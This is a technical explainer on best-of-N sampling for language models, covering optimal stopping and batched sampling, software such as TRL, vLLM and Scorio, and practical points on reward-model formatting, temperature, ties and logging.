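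With a fixed N, a prompt whose second candidate is excellent gets as many candidates as one whose first 30 are poor. The alternative is to draw candidates one at a time and stop when another is no longer worth the compute. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats this as a version of Pandora's Box, an economics problem in which each box costs money to open and contains a random prize.

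If the scores v follow a known distribution and each candidate costs c, the best rule is to continue until the highest score so far reaches a threshold t, where

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v - t, 0)] = c$$

The left side is the average improvement from one more candidate when the best score so far is t. This improvement shrinks as the best score rises, so it exceeds c only while the best score is below t.

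For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, as percentiles are, the left side equals (1 − t)²/2, so t = 1 − √(2c). With c = 0.0005, t is about 0.968. Each candidate has a 3.2 percent chance of exceeding this, so the search takes about 32 draws on average. The candidate that ends it has an average score of 0.984, midway between 0.968 and 1. Reaching the same average with a fixed N takes about 62 candidates, nearly twice as many.

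The number of draws needed varies widely around the average. About 14 percent of prompts would need more than 62, and 4 percent would need more than 100.

### Why real savings are smaller

Drawing responses one at a time is slow. By the timing formula for Llama-3-8B on an H100, a 2,000-token response takes at least 9 seconds, so drawing 32 in a row takes almost five minutes, while best-of-62 in parallel takes about 14 seconds. Stopping rules that draw one response at a time are therefore practical mainly for overnight jobs and other work where nobody is waiting.

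The software must also estimate the score distribution for each prompt from the candidates it draws. Kalayci and colleagues fit a curve to the upper half of the scores so far. They set the threshold on the high side to allow for error, so the software draws some extra candidates.

Score scales cause another difficulty. Because scores are not comparable between prompts, no single threshold suits them all. Kalayci and colleagues therefore estimate κ, the score at the 99th percentile for the current prompt, and convert each score v into an acceptance rate:

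$$\min\left(\frac{2e^v}{e^v + e^\kappa},\, 1\right)$$

A candidate that reaches κ has a rate of 1, and one that falls a point short has a rate of 0.54.

This formula assumes that a one-point difference in score means about the same for every reward model. Jacobson and colleagues found that scores for the same prompt typically had a standard deviation of 0.63 to 0.97 with the two reward models that Kalayci and colleagues used, but only 0.005 to 0.01 with a third, ArmoRM. With a standard deviation of 0.0075, even a candidate three standard deviations below κ would have an acceptance rate of 0.99, so the search would end far too early. Dividing scores by their typical spread largely fixes this. Jacobson and colleagues also convert scores to estimated percentiles, which have the same meaning for every prompt and reward model.

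Kalayci and colleagues tested their method on 200 prompts with four language models. It needed 15 to 35 percent fewer candidates than a fixed N to reach the same acceptance rate on the same prompt, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. The savings are measured in candidates drawn one at a time and exclude the extra waiting time.

### Two batches and the price of waiting

Jacobson and colleagues limit the delay by drawing at most two batches. After the first, the software estimates the percentile u of the best candidate so far. The expected gain from N₂ more candidates is

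$$\frac{N_2}{N_2+1} - u + \frac{u^{N_2+1}}{N_2+1}$$

For each possible N₂, the software subtracts the price of the candidates and of the expected wait. It picks the N₂ with the highest result and draws the second batch only if that result is positive.

Suppose that u is 0.95 and c is again 0.0005. Thirty more candidates should add 2.4 percentile points, and subtracting c for each one removes 1.5, for a net gain of 0.9. If the operator also deducts 0.1 points for each second of waiting, the second batch is worthwhile only if it is expected to take less than about nine seconds. The rule predicts this time from the first batch's measured time, so it draws fewer second batches when the server is busy, even without direct information about the server's load.

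In simulations on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, Jacobson and colleagues measured the share of candidates that could be saved while still matching the reward of best-of-40. With no penalty for waiting, ideal one-at-a-time stopping would have saved 49 percent, but sampling in two batches saved only 25 percent with known percentiles and 10 percent with estimated ones.

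The next table shows the savings when waiting time also counts. Savings are measured on the number of candidates plus the waiting time converted into candidates.

| Share of latency that grows in proportion to N | One second priced at 10 candidates | One second priced at 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Half | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| All | 14.0% | 28.2% |

If latency does not depend on N, a second batch takes as long as the first, so it is better to draw all the candidates at once. If latency is proportional to N, splitting the work adds no waiting time, and stopping early saves both time and candidates. In the middle case, which Jacobson and colleagues consider closer to a typical server, the saving was under 3 percent. Their simulation assumed that latency varies widely and that the first batch's time predicts the second's as well as possible, and both assumptions favour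 the method.

### Shared budgets and acceptable answers

Adaptive methods can save more when many prompts share a budget. AdaBoN (2025), as Jacobson and colleagues describe it, draws a first batch for every prompt and uses the scores to divide the remaining candidates among the prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 16,000 candidates, for example, an operator could draw four for each prompt and allocate the other 12,000 where they should help most. This suits offline jobs. For a single prompt, AdaBoN always uses the whole budget, in two batches, so it draws as many candidates as ordinary best-of-N and takes twice as long.

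For some applications, getting an acceptable answer matters more than getting the best of a large set. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on comparisons in which people could also reject every response. A score above zero then means the response is acceptable for that prompt, which gives scores a common reference point across prompts. The system draws small batches of responses and stops as soon as one contains an acceptable response.

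With ordinary best-of-N, the number of unacceptable answers on difficult prompts more than doubled between N = 1 and N = 32, because the reward model had more chances to overrate a candidate. In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, Rho and Lee's method cut these failures by 70 percent with a strict threshold. With settings chosen for speed, it was over 22 percent faster on average. The strict threshold also lets the system decline to answer or pass the request to a person when no candidate is acceptable, while ordinary best-of-N always returns an answer. But most existing preference data has no option to reject every response, so a developer would usually have to collect new comparisons.

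## What software runs best-of-N, and how is a reward model connected?

In best-of-N sampling, a serving engine such as vLLM generates the candidates, and a few lines of code can score them and return the best one. Hugging Face's TRL, a library for training language models, used to offer a class that did all of this, BestOfNSampler, but its developers have deprecated it. The reward model needs the most care because it returns a score even when its input is badly formatted.

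### TRL's BestOfNSampler

According to Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling*, the class needs a language model, its tokenizer, a scoring function called queries_to_scores and a length sampler, which draws a length for the generated text. Developers can also set the number of responses generated per prompt (sample_size, 4 by default), a random seed and generation settings such as temperature. Despite its name, n_candidates sets how many of the generated responses are returned (1 by default).

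A call works as follows:

1. The developer passes one tokenized prompt, or a batch of them, to the generate method.
2. The model writes sample_size responses to each prompt.
3. The tokenizer turns them back into text, by default without special tokens.
4. The queries_to_scores function takes a list of texts and returns a score for each.
5. The method returns the highest-scoring texts for each prompt, without their scores.

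The documentation doesn't specify whether the texts in step 4 include the prompt. Most reward models need it, so a developer should print what the function receives. The documentation also doesn't specify whether the prompts in a batch run together or one at a time. The timing formula for Llama-3-8B on an H100 gives about five minutes for 32 prompts with four candidates each if they run one at a time, and 19 seconds if they run together.

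Hugging Face's example code can misrank responses because it uses a sentiment classifier as the reward model and reads the "score" field of the output. By default, this field holds the classifier's confidence in its top label, whichever label that is. With a two-label classifier, a response that is 99 percent likely to be negative would tie with one that is 99 percent likely to be positive. The code ranks responses correctly if the model has only one output. Otherwise, the developer should score every response by the probability of the positive label.

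TRL deprecated BestOfNSampler in version 0.24.0, according to Hugging Face's *Releases* page, and the documentation said the class would be removed in 0.25. The notes for 0.25.0 contain the entry "Remove deprecated" but don't name the class, and neither set of notes gives a reason. The documentation page was still online in July 2026, when TRL had reached version 1.8.0, so the class is easy to mistake for a current feature. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the first stable version, mentions no successor. Anyone with an old script that imports the class can install version 0.24.0 or earlier, or replace the call.

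### A short replacement

The replacement takes only a few lines of pseudocode:

```
function best_of_n(prompt, N):
    candidates = engine.generate(prompt, n = N, temperature = 0.8, max_tokens = 4000)
    pairs = [(prompt, c.text) for c in candidates]
    scores = reward_model.score(pairs, batch_size = 16)
    save(prompt, candidates, scores)
    return candidates[argmax(scores)].text
```

Requesting all N responses in a single request lets the engine generate them in parallel from one stored copy of the prompt. The reward model then scores 16 prompt-response pairs at a time, since a larger batch might not fit in memory. An operator with many prompts should submit them all at once and let the engine schedule them.

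In vLLM, the parameter n sets the number of responses. The engine draws each one independently, so some may be identical, as a user complained in the vLLM forum thread *Which version of vLLM supports the best_of parameter in the OpenAI-compatible API?* An older parameter, best_of, generated a larger set of responses and returned the n to which the language model assigned the highest probability. Despite its name, it did not use a reward model. According to an automated answer in the same thread, only v0, the original vLLM engine, supports best_of.

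A response's probability is a poor substitute for a reward. It is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token response has a probability of 11 percent and a 100-token response has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Ranking by total probability therefore favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes most of this bias, but the ranking still favours predictable wording.

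If a hosted model does not accept the `n` parameter, the client can send N separate requests, but the service may return the same response N times if they all use the same random seed.

### Libraries that select from finished candidates

Scorio, a Python library, handles only the selection. Its best_of_n function takes lists of answers and scores and returns the highest-scoring answer. It skips empty or unparseable answers, which a bare argmax would not do.

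Scorio also offers two methods that are less easily swayed by a single overrated answer. The first, majority_of_the_bests, calculates how often each answer would win best-of-N across all the small groups that could be drawn at random from the candidates, with repeats allowed, and returns the most frequent winner. By default, the group size is the square root of the number of candidates, rounded down. Scorio's own example has six candidates, so each group contains two.

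| Answer | Score | Chance of winning a group |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 31% |
| A | 0.60 | 25% |
| A | 0.55 | 19% |
| A | 0.50 | 14% |
| B | 0.40 | 8% |
| C | 0.30 | 3% |

Best-of-N returns B because of its one high score. Answer A wins 58 percent of the groups and B wins 39 percent, so majority_of_the_bests returns A. With 1,000 candidates, a single overrated response would always be chosen by best-of-N but would win only about 3 percent of the groups.

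The other method, best_of_majority, discards answers that make up less than a chosen share of the candidates and returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. The default share is zero, which discards nothing, so the developer has to set a higher one. Both methods count identical answers, so they suit numerical and multiple-choice answers but not essays, where every candidate is different.

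The bestofn package from Interlace AI also generates the candidates, using vLLM or Transformers. The company's examples from AIME, a mathematics competition, show that a plain majority vote can succeed when most candidates are wrong. On one problem, 5 of 32 solutions were correct, and the other 27 gave 25 different answers. No wrong answer could have appeared more than three times, so the correct one won. A vote requires nothing beyond the candidates, so it is worth trying before adding a reward model to a task with short, definite answers. It can't identify a correct answer that appears only once, and Interlace AI trained a separate scoring model for such cases.

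Other tools select responses for training instead of for users. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.topk* describes a component that stores the highest-reward responses to each prompt as training data. Fine-tuning on the best responses is often called rejection sampling, which is easy to confuse with speculative rejection. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many prominent papers use this procedure but it has no canonical implementation.

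### Running speculative rejection

Sun and colleagues have released code for speculative rejection, but it can't run through a hosted text API. The method depends on how full the GPU's memory is, which an API customer can't see or control, so users need the model's weights and a GPU.

The rejection rate is also the same for every prompt. Sun and colleagues expect early scores to be more reliable on some prompts than on others and suggest adapting the rate to each prompt, but leave this for future work.

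Liao and colleagues' method is easier to build on an ordinary serving engine. It drops candidates only once, after 512 tokens, and completes the best 16 of 64. The engine must accept an unfinished response as input, which some hosted services don't allow. If the engine has already discarded the cache for the 16 openings, it has to process their 8,192 tokens again, plus the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an H100 at its peak rate processes those 8,192 tokens in about 0.13 seconds, so the repeated work adds little time.

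### Formatting the reward model's input

A chat model's training data marks where each turn begins and ends, usually with special tokens. This format, called the chat template, differs between model families. The program should therefore convert each candidate response to plain text, put it and the prompt in the reward model's template, and tokenize the result with the reward model's own tokenizer.

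Passing token numbers from the generator to the reward model usually fails because the same number stands for different text in each model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, while Mistral-7B, the basis of the reward model in the main speculative rejection test, has about 32,000. A smaller mistake is to add the start-of-text token twice, once through the template and once through the tokenizer. The reward model still returns a score, but its input no longer matches its training data.

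Two checks catch many of these errors. The first is to score a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one to the same question, and see whether the good one scores higher. The second is to score a response alone and then in a batch with longer ones. The software pads shorter texts to the length of the longest, and a typical reward model's score is read at the last token that isn't padding. If the response's two scores differ by more than a rounding error, the software may be reading the score from the wrong place.

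The first check also reveals a score that runs in the wrong direction. Argmax picks the response with the highest score, but a classifier that returns the probability of toxic content gives higher scores to worse responses, so the program has to reverse the sign.

Long responses can exceed the reward model's input limit. If the limit is 4,096 tokens and the prompt takes 500, only the first 3,596 tokens of a 7,000-token solution fit, or 51 percent. The final answer is cut off, so the score is a partial reward. Cutting from the beginning instead would keep the answer but lose the question. A reward model with a longer limit avoids both problems. For reasoning models, another option is to remove the reasoning and score only the final answer, if the reward model was trained on answers of that kind.

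Some candidates also reach the generation limit before they finish. It is usually best to exclude them, unless every candidate has the same problem.

### Where the reward model runs

Running the generator and the reward model on one GPU is the simplest arrangement, but the reward model's weights leave less memory for candidates. A second GPU frees that memory. If responses finish at different times, it can also score each one as soon as it is complete, so after generation ends the user waits only for the last score. This can save most of the scoring time, which is about four seconds on top of 19 seconds of generation for 128 candidates of 2,000 tokens.

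That second GPU would be idle almost 80 percent of the time. At these rates, one reward-model GPU could score the candidates from about four other GPUs, so a separate card makes more sense for a large service than for a single machine. The real ratio depends on how close generation and scoring each come to the hardware's peak speed, which an operator would have to measure.

### Temperature, duplicates and ties

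Best-of-N works only if the candidates differ. Temperature controls how much they vary. The software divides the model's raw score for each possible next token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a raw score two points higher, the model picks it 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 98 percent at 0.5 and 79 percent at 1.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the top token, so all N candidates should be the same.

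A higher temperature produces more variety but also more errors, so the best setting for a single response may be too low for best-of-N. Top-k and top-p, two common filters that remove unlikely tokens, can also restrict variety. Hugging Face's example configuration for BestOfNSampler turns both off and turns on random sampling. An operator can compare a few temperatures on sample prompts, as with different values of N.

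When responses are duplicated, the program can score one copy and reuse the result, which saves time without changing which response best-of-N returns. The program must still count the duplicates for majority voting and Scorio's two alternative methods, which depend on how often each answer appears.

Different responses can also tie because of rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a two-byte number format whose values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so scores of 8.19 and 8.21 both become 8.1875. Calculating the reward model's final layer in a four-byte format avoids most of these ties. Scorio breaks any that remain by picking the earliest candidate, but an operator who pays to have long answers stored or read aloud might prefer the shortest.

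### Choosing a reward model and keeping the scores

Reward model benchmarks often measure the share of response pairs in which the model scores the better one higher. This is a useful first filter, but best-of-N depends on the very highest scores, where a pairwise test has little data. If one response in 1,000 is bad but the reward model scores it above the rest, only about 0.2 percent of random pairs contain such a response, so the error would barely affect the benchmark result. However, best-of-1,000 would return one of these bad responses most of the time.

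The best reward model also depends on the task. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Armo-RM performed best on GSM8K and Llama-RM performed best on MATH. Operators should therefore compare reward models on prompts from the intended use, at the N they plan to use.

The operator can reuse the responses generated for testing N in this comparison and only has to score them again. For live requests, it is useful to log every candidate and its score, the versions of both models, the temperature and whether the software cut anything off. The operator can then check whether a bad answer was the best candidate available or whether the reward model gave a better one a lower score.

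Sixteen candidates of 2,000 tokens each take up about 128 KB as plain English text, so storing them for a million requests would take about 128 GB. That is affordable, but the rejected candidates may repeat personal information from the prompt or contain harmful text that no user saw. They need the same access limits and deletion rules as the answers sent to users.
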